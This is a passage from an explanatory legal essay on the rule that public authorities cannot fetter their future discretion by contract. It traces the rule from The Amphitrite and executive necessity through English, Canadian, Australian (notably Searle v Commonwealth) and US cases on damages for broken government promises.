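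Barratt was also to get covenants over the other blocks. According to *R v Hammersmith and Fulham LBC, re Beddowe's application* (1987), a summary in a law-report series, the covenants would allow the council to use blocks B to J only as housing and, with some exceptions, to let flats there only on long leases at a minimum premium of £10,000. In practice, the council would be unable to let an empty flat to an ordinary tenant. The council approved the deal shortly before a local election, after which opponents of the deal took control. A tenant called Beddowes challenged it.

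In *Regina v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council, ex parte Beddowes* (1987), the Court of Appeal upheld the covenants by two to one. Lord Justice Fox recognised that the council had overlapping powers, one to create restrictive covenants and others to manage the flats as housing. A council cannot bind its successors just by declaring a policy, but it can do so by validly using one statutory power in a way that limits another. To decide whether the council had done so validly, he looked for the main purpose for which it held the estate and treated all the other powers as subordinate to that purpose.

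The purpose was to provide housing in the district. Fox accepted that councils had historically done this by renting homes out, but since 1980 Parliament had given their tenants a right to buy, so he thought homes for owner-occupiers served the purpose too. The covenants were not a fetter if the council could reasonably regard them as furthering that purpose. He was also influenced by the practical difficulties, since the council needed money for repairs, could not sell the whole estate at once, and already had 189 empty flats.

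Sir Denys Buckley, who agreed with him, reasoned that if an authority could never take on a reasonable obligation because it might later want to act differently, the rule against fettering would itself fetter the authority's freedom to use its powers as it thought fit.

Lord Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the council's main aim was to stop its political successors from changing its housing policy, which was not a proper reason to use the power. The majority answered that the policy served a housing purpose and that the council had to keep going with it to make it work. Both views could be true of the same councillors, who may have believed in owner-occupation and also wanted to stop a newly elected council from reversing the policy.

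Fox's approach favours authorities because he described the purpose broadly, and almost anything a council might do with flats provides housing. If he had described the purpose as providing homes for people who could not afford to buy, he would probably have found the covenants incompatible with it.

The Court of Appeal described a purpose much more narrowly in *R (on the application of Kilby) v Basildon DC* (2007). Basildon council's standard tenancy agreement allowed it to change the terms only if a special meeting, with a quarter of the tenants represented, approved. The council wanted to make several changes, including removing this clause, and it consulted the tenants but did not seek the meeting's approval. The Housing Act 1985 gave councils a power to vary tenancies by notice.

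The judges held that the clause could not bind the council. *Kilby, Regina (on the Application of) v Basildon District Council* records their finding that the power served the single purpose of regulating these tenancies, and that a clause blocking its use was "simply incompatible" with it. Lord Justice Rix pointed out that a council may have thousands of homes and could not manage them if it needed each tenant's agreement to a change. That is a good reason for Parliament to have created the power, but a weaker objection to the clause, which required one meeting rather than each tenant's agreement. However, the clause let tenants veto any change, and the Act had left the decision to the council.

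### Three storeys on the harbour, and rates for twenty years

Outside England, two courts have refused to let local authorities commit themselves on matters that the legislature expected them to keep deciding.

The first dispute was over land at the Inner Harbour in Victoria, British Columbia. A developer, Pacific National Investments, agreed to buy 22 acres from a public corporation on condition that the city rezoned the land. Its plans included three-storey buildings on two lots that were partly under water. The city passed the zoning in 1987, and the company developed the other three lots first. In 1993, under public pressure, a newly elected council banned homes on the two water lots and limited buildings there to one storey.

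The company accepted that the city could rezone, but argued that the city had implicitly promised to keep the zoning unchanged for a reasonable time and should pay for breaking that promise. The trial judge agreed. He thought the promise could not stop a future council from rezoning but could still make the city liable in damages. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision.

The company lost four to three in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Pacific National Investments Ltd. v. Victoria (City) et al* (2000). The majority held that the city had no capacity to make such a promise, whether or not it would have made commercial sense. Zoning is a legislative power, and a council may not restrict its successors' use of it by contract, directly or indirectly. The majority relied on the wording and history of the province's legislation and on earlier cases. Justice Bastarache, for the dissenters, thought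 that a city that must compensate a developer is still free to rezone, and that cities need to be able to make reliable deals with developers.

This disagreement is hard to resolve in general terms. A council that must pay a developer millions may well leave the zoning alone, as the majority feared. But the company had bought land and built on it in reliance on the zoning, and the majority's ruling left it to bear the cost of the city's change of mind. The court did leave the company another claim, for unjust enrichment, which allows someone to recover a benefit that another party has no good reason to keep. In *Pacific National Investments Ltd. v. Victoria (City)* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada awarded the company payment for improvements it had made in the mistaken belief that its agreement was enforceable. The city argued that having to pay would be an indirect fetter, but this time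 the court rejected the argument.

The other refusal came from New South Wales, where councils raise money through rates, a tax on land. Wentworth Shire Council had agreed with a mine operator to fix the rates on the operator's land for 20 years. In *Peregrine Mineral Sands v Wentworth Shire Council* (2014), the state's Court of Appeal held that the council had no power to do this. Allens explains that the council had a statutory duty to fix rates each year. If it set the fifteenth year's rate in the first year, it could not make the decision that the statute required in the fifteenth.

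### What tips the balance

The importance of the power seems to matter most. Crown Law reports that in *Searle*, the Australian case about the sailor's training, the leading judge listed possible ways to confine the rule, including applying it only to powers fundamental to an authority's purpose and existence. Many of the decisions above fit this fairly well. A harbour body must be able to build on harbour land and a city has to plan its streets, but a town can run a park without building lavatories in it. But lawyers can argue about what is fundamental. At Fulham Court, the result depended on whether the council's job was to provide housing or to provide rented housing.

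Duration matters less than how often the legislature wants the authority to decide. The Wolverhampton company had at least 99 years, and the promise about the park at Bournemouth had no end date, yet neither was a fetter. The promise about rates at Wentworth lasted only 20 years, but on the court's reasoning even a two-year promise should fail, because the council had to decide every year. Length is still some evidence of incompatibility, because a long promise is more likely to run into a foreseeable conflict.

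Courts are also more likely to uphold a promise that lets the authority use its power if it pays to do so. The council could redraft its doubtful promise to the owner of the shopping centre this way. Instead of agreeing to license no traders for ten years, it could agree to pay the owner £5,000 for each trader it licensed. It could still consider every application and grant the good ones. An English court would probably be more willing to uphold this than an outright ban, provided the payments were not so large that the council would in practice refuse everyone. The majority in the Canadian zoning case might well have called even this an indirect fetter.

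## The Amphitrite and the doctrine of executive necessity

To apply the incompatibility test, a judge asks why Parliament gave the authority its power. This is harder when the power does not come from a statute, as is often the case in war and foreign affairs. In *Rederiaktiebolaget Amphitrite v The King* (1921), a King's Bench Division case about a wartime promise by the British government, Mr Justice Rowlatt said that government cannot by contract restrict its future executive action. This much broader rule is known as the doctrine of executive necessity. Taken literally, it would free ministers from many contracts that the incompatibility test would uphold, without their owing the other party anything.

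### A promise to a Swedish ship

In 1918 the British authorities could detain neutral ships that entered British ports. Before sending the *Amphitrite* to Britain, the Swedish company that owned her asked for an assurance that she would be released. The British legation (diplomatic mission) in Stockholm replied that she would be if she brought a full cargo of which at least 60 per cent was approved goods. The company sent her with such a cargo, but the government broke its undertaking and refused her clearance, the permission a ship needs to leave port.

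The owners claimed damages for breach of contract by petition of right, then the procedure for suing the Crown. The Crown had no general immunity from such claims. *Public Power and Private Obligation* (O'Byrne, 1992) quotes Lord Watson, who in 1886 already regarded it as settled law that a person could recover damages when the Crown broke a valid contract. The owners therefore had to show that they had a valid contract.

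Rowlatt held that they did not, for two reasons. First, the legation had merely stated how the government intended to act if the ship arrived with the right cargo. Second, the government could not use a contract to hamper its freedom in matters that concern the welfare of the state. Executive action, he said, "must necessarily be determined by the needs of the community when the question arises".

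He made an exception for commercial contracts. If the government had bought the ship's cargo and then refused to pay, the owners could have sued it like any other buyer.

### Intention or power

If the owners lost because the government had not intended to bind itself, the case is a fairly ordinary decision about a loosely worded letter, and a government that wants to be bound need only say so clearly. If they lost because the government had no power to make the promise, clearer words would not have helped, and they would have lost even with a signed contract for which they had paid.

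Rowlatt joined the two grounds, which textbooks tend to separate. His main reason for finding no contract was that the government could not make one of this kind. Without that reason, the point about intention looks weak, because the legation was answering a question about a named ship and set a condition, which the owners met at their own expense. A private harbour company that had written the same letter would probably have been bound.

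Judges and scholars have disagreed about what the case decided. Peter Hogg, a leading scholar of the law on suing governments, thought the decision was based on the government's lack of power. Mr Justice Bright, in a South Australian case about a telephone, thought there had been no contract in *The Amphitrite*. Mr Justice Denning had taken much the same view in *Robertson v Minister of Pensions* (1949).

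The War Office wrote to Robertson, an army officer, that it accepted his disability as due to his military service, so he did not obtain further medical evidence. The Minister of Pensions, who was by then responsible for such claims, later decided that the disability had another cause. Denning held the Crown to the War Office's letter. He considered Rowlatt's broad statement unnecessary to the decision in *The Amphitrite*, because the legation had only expressed an intention. In his view, the Crown could plead executive necessity only if the contract, properly read, allowed this or contained an implied term to that effect.

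Denning thereby turned a limit on the government's power into a question about what the contract means, so shipowners who insisted on a clause ruling out the defence would win.

*Robertson* is not a strong test of the doctrine, however. The War Office had given its view on a past event, the cause of a disability, and the Minister disagreed with that view even though no emergency had since required the government to reopen the question. In 1951, the House of Lords also rejected Denning's wider idea that people may rely on whatever officials say about their own authority. His reading of *The Amphitrite* did not depend on that idea, but it had only the authority of one High Court judge disagreeing with another.

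Today the ship's owners would probably rely on legitimate expectation, since the government made a clear promise to one company, which acted on it. As in *Coughlan*, a court could weigh the promise against the public interest in breaking it. But judicial review would be of limited use to the owners, because a judge might order officials to reconsider releasing the ship and would not normally award damages for lost trade.

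### Did Rowlatt have any authority?

Critics complain that Rowlatt cited no authority for his broad proposition. He argued by analogy from the Crown's right to dismiss its servants at will, which exists so that ministers can remove people they no longer want. That employment rule is weak support for a principle covering every government promise that affects public welfare.

But the basic idea was not new. The trustees at Ayr had lost on similar reasoning in 1883, and in 1919 the High Court of Australia had struck down the agreement to auction a public park. In both cases the judges could check an Act to see what the holder of the power was allowed to promise. Rowlatt extended the idea to executive action in general but had no comparable way to decide how far it should go. The criticism is therefore strongest against the breadth of his rule.

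Blackshield (2006), in *Constitutional Issues Affecting Public Private Partnerships*, connects the rule to an older and more respected principle, that one Parliament cannot bind the next. The comparison is limited, because Parliament makes the law and can change it, whereas ministers are subject to it. Parliament's freedom to repeal an Act therefore does not imply that a minister may break a contract without paying.

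### When is a contract commercial?

The exception for commercial contracts is hard to apply because the same document often contains both a government purchase or sale and a promise about the government's public powers.

Suppose the government had chartered the *Amphitrite* to carry coal at a daily rate and agreed to release her on 1 July. The charter is plainly commercial, and the government must pay the hire. But the release clause concerns the same wartime power as the legation's letter. If a judge treats the whole contract as commercial, the owners can avoid Rowlatt's rule by putting the promise in a charter. If the judge treats the clause separately, classifying the contract as commercial doesn't determine whether the clause binds the government.

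In *L'Huillier v Victoria* (1996), the Australian judge Callaway suggested looking at the character of the discretion instead of the character of the contract. As Blackshield explains, when the holder should use the power also matters. Officials could properly decide whether to release the *Amphitrite* only when she was due to leave, so a promise made months earlier could not count as using the power. This resembles Lord Browne-Wilkinson's objection to deciding "now for then". Timing explains the result better than the word "commercial" does, although a judge still has to decide which powers the government must keep for later.

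I-CONnect describes a 2013 Canadian case about an agreement in which Ontario promised its First Nations that the Crown would appoint their representative to the board of a lottery commission. Five years later, the Crown still had not done so. The province argued that making the appointment was a prerogative power, which no contract could fetter. Justice Lederer rejected the argument because the agreement was a business contract that settled who was entitled to a successful casino's profits.

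The result seems fair, since the province made a bargain and then failed to carry out part of it. But choosing who sits on a public board looks more like governing than trading. A judge who started by asking what kind of discretion was involved might well have found the case harder.

O'Byrne offers a more basic reason to doubt the line. When a government enters the market, she argues, it keeps its power to coerce people and its duty to govern, and it can return to those roles later, while the other party has no such roles. On this view, a government never becomes an ordinary trader, even when it signs an ordinary contract. That could justify giving the government more freedom, because it has to respond to public needs, or giving the people who deal with it more protection, because it can change the rules.

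### Escaping a bad bargain

The most serious complaint is that ministers could use executive necessity to escape any contract they come to regret. Almost everything a government does affects public welfare, and money saved by breaking a bad contract can be spent on something else. If ministers can decide for themselves when the public interest requires a breach, they can justify breaking almost any contract.

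J.D.B. Mitchell, a constitutional lawyer, compared English, American and French law in *The Contracts of Public Authorities* (1954). He accepted that government needs some protection but wanted a stricter threshold. Under his approach, a court would decline to enforce a contract if doing so would prevent or seriously impede an essential government activity. A government could meet that standard when holding ships during a supply crisis, but not when leaving a lease because offices are cheaper elsewhere. Mitchell also looked to French law, which lets the state alter some of its contracts in the public interest but requires it to compensate the other party.

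Peter Hogg argued that ministers need protection from court orders that would force them to act against the public interest, but that they can usually pay damages without giving up any freedom. If necessary, they can ask Parliament either to remove the claim or to withhold the money.

A dispute over a telephone shows the strength of his argument. In late 1971 a man called Abbott applied for a telephone at his new office in South Australia and wrote that it must be installed by 4 January "for sure". The post office began the work, but its linesmen went on strike. It did not use anyone else to finish the job because it feared the strike would spread and shut down the whole telephone system. Abbott got his telephone on 3 February and sued.

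The appeal court ruled against him by two to one. Bright, joined by one colleague, held that the post office had promised only to connect the telephone within a reasonable time. Bright would have rejected a defence of executive necessity, because the post office could not identify a specific statutory or prerogative power to leave the telephone unconnected.

The 1976 case note *Director of Posts and Telegraphs v. Abbott*, by a lecturer at the University of Sydney, criticised both points. It argues that Abbott had a firm promise and should have received damages, which came to less than $400. Officials would have been very unlikely to risk a shutdown of the telephone system to save that sum. The search for a specific power also made little sense, because doing nothing requires no special legal power.

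The note argues that if Abbott had asked the court to order the connection, the judges should have refused without needing any special doctrine. Courts do not make even a private company perform a contract if that would cut off an essential service to everyone else. In an American case the note cites, judges refused to enforce a contract against a power company because doing so would have left a heavily populated area without electricity. If the ordinary law already prevents dangerous orders, executive necessity adds only an excuse not to pay damages.

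That goes a little too far. A sum of $400 cannot influence a government, but a very large one might, and the majority in the Canadian zoning case worried about that. Hogg's answer that Parliament can remove the claim is realistic, at least in Britain. In 1965 Parliament passed an Act to cancel compensation that the House of Lords had just held payable for oil installations destroyed in Burma during the Second World War. But it is a blunt answer, because it takes away the injured party's right after a court has recognised it.

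Another way to limit the doctrine is to apply the ordinary rule of frustration, which ends a contract if later events make performance fundamentally different from what the parties agreed. Blackshield reports an argument by Nicholas Seddon, the Australian specialist on government contracts, that frustration can cover government action taken for the public good. Normally a party cannot rely on an event it caused, but Seddon thought that this rule exists to stop people from profiting from their own wrongdoing, and that a government acting for the public has done no wrong. Frustration would at least require more than inconvenience. It would not have helped the shipowners much, since it releases both sides from further performance and normally provides no damages for the broken promise.

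### The case for holding the ship

The best argument for Rowlatt's rule is the situation in which he applied it. By 1918 merchant shipping was part of the war, and governments controlled neutral ships through fuel, cargo and permission to sail. *Nelson's history of the war*, a contemporary series by John Buchan, describes how Britain supplied bunker coal (ships' fuel) only to neutral ships whose owners agreed to conditions, including that no ship they owned, chartered or controlled would trade with an enemy port. The Americans used similar methods. A diplomatic document published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian concerns two Swedish ships that American officials would not allow to leave with their fuel oil unless a wartime agency approved their voyage and trade.

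Relations with Sweden could also change quickly. In June 1917 a member of Parliament complained that a Swedish minefield had trapped more than sixty British merchant ships in the Baltic (Hansard, 1917). A British official who had promised in May to release a Swedish ship would have had good reason to reconsider. He might also have learned something about the owner's trade with Germany that he could not reveal in court.

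In these conditions, a government that could not detain the ship would have been bound by a judgment made before the relevant facts existed. A judge would also have been poorly placed to decide months later whether the country had needed her, which is a good reason not to order her release. The owners also knew they were dealing with a country at war, though that was why they had asked for the assurance.

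It is less clear why the shipowners should also have borne the loss. The best answer is that the government may have to break many promises at once. If it had to hold 200 ships and owed each owner £40,000, the £8 million bill might make it hesitate when hesitation was most dangerous. But the British government was then spending about £7 million a day, so the bill would hardly have affected whether it kept ships it badly needed.

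Refusing to pay would also have hurt Britain by deterring shipowners. Suppose a voyage earned an owner £10,000 if all went well and cost him £40,000 if Britain detained the ship. If he thought there was a 25 per cent chance of detention, he would expect to lose £2,500 on average and would keep the ship at home. He would sail only if he put the chance below 20 per cent. A credible promise of compensation would remove this deterrent, and Britain would get its approved goods. The wartime defence therefore supports the freedom to detain the ship much better than the freedom to refuse compensation.

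### A ruling that nobody has overruled

According to I-CONnect, English courts have followed *The Amphitrite* a few times and never expressly overruled it. But in *Crown Lands v Page* the Court of Appeal protected the Crown by refusing to imply a promise about its public powers, so later judges had less need for a rule as broad as Rowlatt's.

In 2005 lawyers for Diana Elias, whom the Japanese had interned as a child in Hong Kong, cited *The Amphitrite* to challenge the criteria of a compensation scheme. She won because the scheme discriminated on racial grounds, but her argument about fettering failed. In 2014 the Supreme Court held in *Sandiford*, without mentioning *The Amphitrite*, that ministers may adopt a blanket policy about a prerogative power.

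The two decisions are consistent because ministers can drop a policy but cannot simply drop a binding contract, and it was the binding contract that troubled Rowlatt. Adam Perry, in the I-CONnect post, saw no great difference here between a policy and a contract, so he thought reconciling the decisions would take some ingenuity. The distinction doesn't answer his complaint that ministers with a blanket policy may never ask whether the public's needs have changed.

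Courts elsewhere have continued to support the doctrine. South Africa's highest court endorsed Rowlatt's statement of it in the 1950s, and the Canadian judge in the casino case made much the same distinction as Rowlatt, also without citing him.

Australian judges have been more openly critical. Lionel Hogg, an Australian lawyer, calls *The Amphitrite* the high-water mark of executive necessity and notes that judges of the High Court of Australia twice said Rowlatt had put the principle too generally. One of those cases, in 1984, concerned trainee secret agents who had alarmed guests and staff at a Melbourne hotel during an exercise. The government had promised to keep their names secret, and they asked the court to stop it from giving the names to the police. The court refused because the promise could not be allowed to obstruct a criminal investigation, an ordinary limit on contracts that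 applies to private parties too.

Hogg adds that ministers cannot use executive necessity to avoid a contract that a statute requires or specifically authorises the government to make, since carrying out the contract is part of carrying out the law. They have to ask the legislature to change the law instead.

A 2012 dispute over a rifle range in Sydney tested the doctrine. The Australian government owned the land and had licensed a shooting association to use it, but wanted to transfer it to the state for public recreation. As Seddon recounts in *Can governments break contracts* (2020), the judge held that executive necessity did not entitle the government to break the licence. A new public park would have been a real benefit, but the need for it was much less pressing than the need for a ship in wartime. According to Hogg, the judge also rejected the academic suggestion that a government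 may break a contract with impunity whenever the contract obstructs its policies.

Australian ministers can protect themselves more reliably by negotiating the freedom they want into the contract. Seddon notes that the national government routinely includes a clause allowing it to end a contract "for convenience", though the rifle association's licence had none. A supplier can see the clause before signing and adjust its price, which the owners of the *Amphitrite* had no chance to do.

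In *Searle* (2019), the most recent detailed judicial treatment, the New South Wales Court of Appeal found the limits of the fettering doctrine uncertain and ill-defined, and upheld a sailor's claim for damages against the government. Seddon still describes the claim that a government may simply break its contracts as controversial. In Australia, little remains of that claim beyond the government's protection from orders that would force it to use a public power against the public interest, and courts' reluctance to find unwritten promises about such powers. In England, Rowlatt's broader statement has never been formally rejected, but a minister who relied on it to escape an ordinary commercial contract would face Rowlatt's own exception for such contracts.

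## Who pays when government changes its mind

Britain had good reasons to hold the *Amphitrite* in 1918, but much weaker ones for leaving the ship's owners with the loss. A court can leave an authority free to use its power according to the facts at the time and still make it compensate the people whose contracts it breaks.

This is the damages-only approach, which relies on the distinction in contract law between ordering performance and awarding damages. When somebody breaks a contract, a court can sometimes order them to do what they promised (specific performance) or forbid them to do what they promised not to do (an injunction). More often it awards damages, a sum meant to put the injured party where they would have been if the contract had been kept. Unlike an order to perform, damages leave an authority free to change its mind as long as it pays compensation.

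The council promised the owner of a shopping centre that it would not license street traders outside the centre for ten years. If a court treats the promise as void, the council can license a trader without paying the owner anything. Under the damages-only approach, it can still license the trader but must pay the owner for lost rent.

### An aside in an airline case

In the 1977 *Ansett* case, Mr Justice Mason, who later decided *Quin* as Chief Justice of Australia, noted a suggestion that a discretion remains free enough if the contract is valid but "enforceable only by way of action for damages". Colin Biggers & Paisley's *New South Wales Court of Appeal provides clarity* quotes the passage.

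Mason's own version was narrow, as Allens' *Searle v Commonwealth of Australia [2019] NSWCA 127* explains. He had in mind a government that promises somebody a licence when a statute leaves the decision to an official who is not a party to the contract. The official must be free to refuse the licence, but the government can pay damages for breaking its promise. If a statute had approved a contract containing a promise about how officials would use a power, Mason saw no fetter. He thought a court might compel officials to keep such a promise if the statute required them to.

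Mason dissented in *Ansett*, so his remarks did not bind later courts. Seddon names four cases between 1996 and 2014 in which Australian judges supported the idea without having to apply it. An Australian court first applied it in 2019, in *Searle v Commonwealth*.

### The sailor's certificate

Searle joined the Royal Australian Navy as a marine technician in January 2011, aged 18. He committed to serve at least four years and acknowledged that his enlistment was not a contract. Under an old rule that still applies to the armed forces, the Crown does not make employment contracts with those who serve it.

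In June the Navy instructed him and many other recruits to sign a separate training contract, which was expressly binding. The Navy promised to train him over four years for a Certificate IV in Engineering, a qualification that civilian employers recognise, and he promised to attend and do the work.

The Navy then changed its mind about the training its technicians needed. In June 2014 it announced that sailors with these contracts would not get the certificate. Searle left the Navy in December 2015 without one. Two months later he sued the Commonwealth, Australia's national government, for himself and the other sailors, arguing that the certificate would have got him a better-paid civilian job.

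According to Seddon, the Commonwealth realised only very late that it could rely on the rule against fettering. It argued that the contract restricted naval command, the power to direct sailors. The trial judge, Mr Justice Fagan, agreed in 2018. Officers had to be able to post Searle to a ship, suspend his course for an urgent deployment or change its content when the Navy bought new equipment. He held that the Commonwealth had no power to make a contract that restricted these decisions.

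Fagan also thought that Searle had given nothing in return for the Navy's promise, because he already had to do any training the Navy ordered. Fagan assessed the damages at A$60,000 in case an appeal court disagreed.

The New South Wales Court of Appeal disagreed on both points in May 2019. Searle's minimum service would have ended on 17 January 2015, but the training contract ran until 4 April. By signing it, he promised the Navy eleven more weeks of service, which was enough to make the contract binding.

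The court's president, Andrew Bell, gave the main judgment on fettering, and his two colleagues agreed. The Commonwealth accepted that it could make training contracts unless the rule against fettering prevented it. Bell found that this contract had not really restricted naval command. Officers had dropped the certificate when they no longer wanted it. If Searle had asked a court to make the Navy train him while it needed him at sea, a judge could have refused.

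On the remaining issue, the money, Crown Law reports that the court thought A$60,000 "minuscule" beside Australia's defence spending and could not see how the sum would inhibit anybody in command.

The sum was a rough estimate. A consultant on pay and human resources, giving evidence for Searle, suggested that someone with the certificate would earn about A$15,000 a year more than someone with Searle's qualifications. Fagan allowed for the chance that suitable jobs would not always be available, and for the certificate mattering less as Searle gained experience. He settled on the equivalent of four years' difference in pay. The Commonwealth objected that this was speculation, but the appeal judges accepted that damages for a lost opportunity are bound to be approximate.

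The Commonwealth never argued that the contract contained an unwritten term allowing the Navy to redirect or suspend Searle's training, according to Aisles' *Plaintiff Seeks Damages for Breach of Naval Training Contract*, a summary of a later ruling in the same litigation. If a court had accepted such a term, the Navy might not have broken the contract.

### Six ways to narrow the rule

Bell thought the rule against fettering was too vague to apply to contracts without some limit. Crown Law lists the six possible limits he identified:

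1. **The power.** The rule could protect only powers that are fundamental to an authority's purpose and existence, or only decisions about policy.
2. **The discretion.** The court could ask whether the holder can use the discretion only once or from time to time.
3. **The contract.** The court could distinguish commercial contracts from governmental ones.
4. **The degree of conflict.** A slight or unlikely restriction would not make the contract invalid.
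5. **An implied term.** The court could read every such contract as leaving the authority free to use its public powers.
6. **The remedy.** The court could refuse orders that would actually fetter the authority but still award damages.

Searle might well have lost under some of these approaches. Command is one of a navy's most fundamental powers, and officers use it every day. A promise about training sailors is also hard to classify as purely commercial. A court that looked at the degree of conflict would probably have upheld his contract, but it could have struck down an identical one if the Navy had suddenly needed the sailor at sea. An implied term would have kept the contract valid while letting the Navy drop the training without paying.

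Bell preferred to limit the remedy because the authority can then respond to new circumstances and the other party still gets something for the broken promise. He objected that treating the whole contract as void was crude and often unfair.

He also argued that if Parliament gives an authority a broad power to make contracts, a court should hesitate to read it as a power to make only contracts that do not fetter a discretion. Judges have never managed to define a fetter precisely, so under that reading an authority could not be sure which contracts it could make.

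According to Allens, the approach applies only if the authority had the power to make the contract and the contract is not contrary to public policy. Allens notes that a statute can still rule out a promise by prescribing how an authority must use its power, as with the 20-year promise on land rates in *Peregrine*. A developer cannot rely on *Searle* to recover damages for breach of such a promise.

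### When the price is too high

Some academic lawyers had warned that the prospect of paying damages could itself stop an authority from using its power. Bell accepted that this was possible in principle and treated it as a question of degree and public policy.

Suppose the street-trading council spends £60 million a year and its promise to the shopping centre has six years left to run. If it licenses one trader and the centre loses £6,000 a year in rent, the damages come to £36,000. That is 0.06 per cent of a year's budget, which is unlikely to influence the councillors. Now suppose the council is considering a daily market with sixty stalls, which would cause the centre's main tenants to leave. If the damages would be £9 million, or 15 per cent of the budget, councillors may vote against a market they believe the town needs because they would have to close libraries to pay the damages.

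But the prospect of paying damages can sometimes improve a decision. If the market is worth £2 million to the town and costs the centre's owner £9 million, the council probably ought to leave the street alone. A council that could ignore the owner's loss might go ahead anyway. Damages become a problem when the market is worth more than £9 million to residents but brings the council only a few thousand pounds in fees. The council would then struggle to pay the damages, even though the town would be better off with the market. The problem is more serious when the benefit is public safety, which earns the council nothing.

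The comparison also depends on whose budget is used. Bell compared A$60,000 with all of Australia's defence spending. An officer deciding whether to cancel a course would more naturally compare the damages with the cost of running the course, at least if the damages came out of the training budget. If the treasury pays, the officer may not consider the damages at all.

Governments sometimes cancel contracts even when doing so is very expensive. Michaels, Forsterling and colleagues (2022), in *Contracting better to avoid the rule against fettering*, give the example of the East-West Link, a A$22.8 billion project in Victoria. The state's Labor Party promised to cancel the project, and did so after winning the election in late 2014. Victoria's auditor-general later put the cost of the abandoned project at more than A$1.1 billion, roughly 2 per cent of what the state spent in a year. Ministers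 who had made a public promise accepted this cost, but we can learn little from their example about governments that quietly kept a contract because leaving it was too expensive.

Michaels and colleagues think that a court applying *Searle* could treat even an agreed compensation clause as a fetter if the sum were large enough. Hogg expects this only when the potential damages are very substantial. It would still be awkward if a company that had invested hundreds of millions got nothing because its loss was too big, while a sailor with A$60,000 at stake recovered all of it. A court could avoid this by reducing the award to an amount that would not deter the authority, but Bell did not have to decide what should happen.

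### An objection from the government's lawyers

Crown Law, which advises the Queensland government, doubts that the damages-only approach answers the original question. A promise ordinarily binds an authority only if the authority had the power to make it. If Parliament meant the holder of a power to keep deciding how to use it, a promise to use it in a particular way may be beyond the holder's powers, in which case breaking the promise cannot lead to damages.

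Crown Law reads Bell as in effect allowing an authority to promise how it will use a power, as long as no court would order it to keep the promise and the damages would be too low to make it feel compelled to. Crown Law has a point, because the size of a possible award is an odd way to decide whether an authority had the power to sign a contract, especially since nobody may know the amount until years later.

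Bell's best reply is that the Navy used two different powers, its power to make contracts when it signed and its power of command when it cancelled the training. Parliament could intend the Navy to have both, and to pay when one interfered with the other. This reply is convincing when the authority has a general power to contract, but less so when the only relevant power is the one it has promised to use in a certain way.

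Crown Law advises public bodies to take more care to keep fetters out of their contracts, because after *Searle* a court may be more likely to award damages than to find the contract void. If public bodies follow this advice, *Searle* will have made governments more careful about what they promise, which would benefit the people who contract with them even if few ever sue.

### The other sailors

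Lawyerly, a legal news site, reported that the Commonwealth was preparing to ask the High Court of Australia for permission to appeal. But the Court of Appeal's ruling still governed the case when the trial court turned to the other sailors.

In June 2023 Mr Justice Garling decided nine more claims. AAP's *Payouts for navy recruits denied trade certificates* reports awards of A$40,000 to A$125,000, before adjustments for interest and tax. One of the claimants, Stephen Trappett, received A$85,000. He had planned to give the Navy four years to persuade him to stay, but after three years he learned that he would not get the certificate. The Navy offered him a lower one that would have required three more years of service.

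The nine awards totalled A$735,000 (Cameronne, 2023, *Sailors win damages in Navy training class action*). Two months later, *With settlement attempts a bust, Navy training class action goes to referee* (Cameronne, 2023) reported that settlement talks had failed and that a referee would work out the damages for 290 former sailors. If they all received the average of the nine awards, about A$82,000, the total would be nearly A$24 million, though the nine may not be typical. That is about a twentieth of one per cent of the roughly A$50 billion a year that Australia was then spending on defence, but it would be much larger relative to the cost of an engineering course.

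Damages were also slow to arrive. By late October 2025, more than fourteen years after Searle signed his contract, the referee had reported but the court was still hearing arguments about the total (Supreme Court of NSW, 2025).

Outside this litigation, courts seem to have rarely had reason to apply or question *Searle*. Academic lawyers still disagree about the rule itself. In an article in the *Journal of Contract Law* (volume 40, part 1), Rupert Williamson argues that there is no single fettering doctrine for contracts, and that judges have confused six different doctrines. If he is right, limiting the remedy may suit only some of the cases.

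### The American government as a contractor

In the United States, the Tucker Act achieved much the same result as the damages-only approach long before *Searle*. The federal government can be sued only if it consents, and under the Act it consents to claims for breach of contract, but only for money. The Congressional Research Service's *When Congressional Legislation Interferes with Existing Contracts* (2012) explains that a contractor cannot use these claims to make the government perform.

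A contractor who wants damages must then get past two defences that private companies do not have.

In *Horowitz v United States* (1925), a man had bought surplus silk from the army's Ordnance Department. The silk arrived late, after its price had fallen, because a separate government agency that ran the railways had stopped carrying silk as freight. The Supreme Court rejected his claim because the government is not liable as a contractor for its "public and general" acts as sovereign. The embargo would also have delayed silk bought from a private company, and he could not have held that seller liable. The sovereign acts defence, as this rule is known, puts people who contract with the government in the same position as those who contract with private parties.

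The defence does not protect the government when it uses legislation to improve its own bargains. In one case, a nuclear utility had a contract to buy enriched uranium from the government at a set price, and Congress later made utilities pay into a fund for cleaning up contaminated enrichment plants. A court allowed the defence because it thought Congress was dealing with pollution rather than raising the old price. Another court held the government liable when Congress, to save money, changed how rents were calculated under existing housing contracts. The two kinds of legislation can be hard to tell apart in practice, since a government short of money can usually describe a saving as a public benefit.

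Under the unmistakability doctrine, a federal agency can't contract away Congress's power to regulate unless Congress has clearly authorised it. Courts will find that the government has surrendered a sovereign power only if it did so in unmistakable terms. The doctrine resembles the English courts' refusal in *Cory* and *Page* to find unwritten promises about public powers. If courts had applied the doctrine to every contract that new legislation might affect, contractors could seldom have recovered anything.

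### Winstar and the risk of a new law

The Supreme Court limited both defences in *United States v Winstar Corp.* (1996). During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, many American savings institutions, known as thrifts, were failing. The government insured their deposits and would have had to pay if they closed, so regulators persuaded healthier thrifts to take them over.

They did this partly through accounting. Suppose a failing thrift had assets of $100 million and debts of $130 million. A buyer would take on a gap of $30 million, which could leave it without the minimum capital thrifts had to hold. Regulators let the buyer treat the gap as an asset called supervisory goodwill, count it towards the required capital, and write it off over many years.

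In 1989 Congress stopped thrifts from counting this goodwill. Many of the buyers immediately fell below the minimum, and regulators closed some of them. Three thrifts sued, and the government replied that its regulators could not have promised that Congress would not change the law.

The court ruled for the thrifts by seven votes to two, though no single opinion had the full support of a majority. Justice Souter, who wrote the leading opinion, read the contracts as promises to bear the loss if the law changed, not as promises that the law would stay the same. Woolhandler (2026), in *Contracts, Grants, and the Limits of Executive Discretion*, also describes the government as having taken on the risk of legal change. Because Congress remained free to regulate thrifts however it liked, Souter saw no surrender of sovereign power, which would have required unmistakable terms. The sovereign acts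 defence also failed, because much of the new law's impact fell on the government's own contracts.

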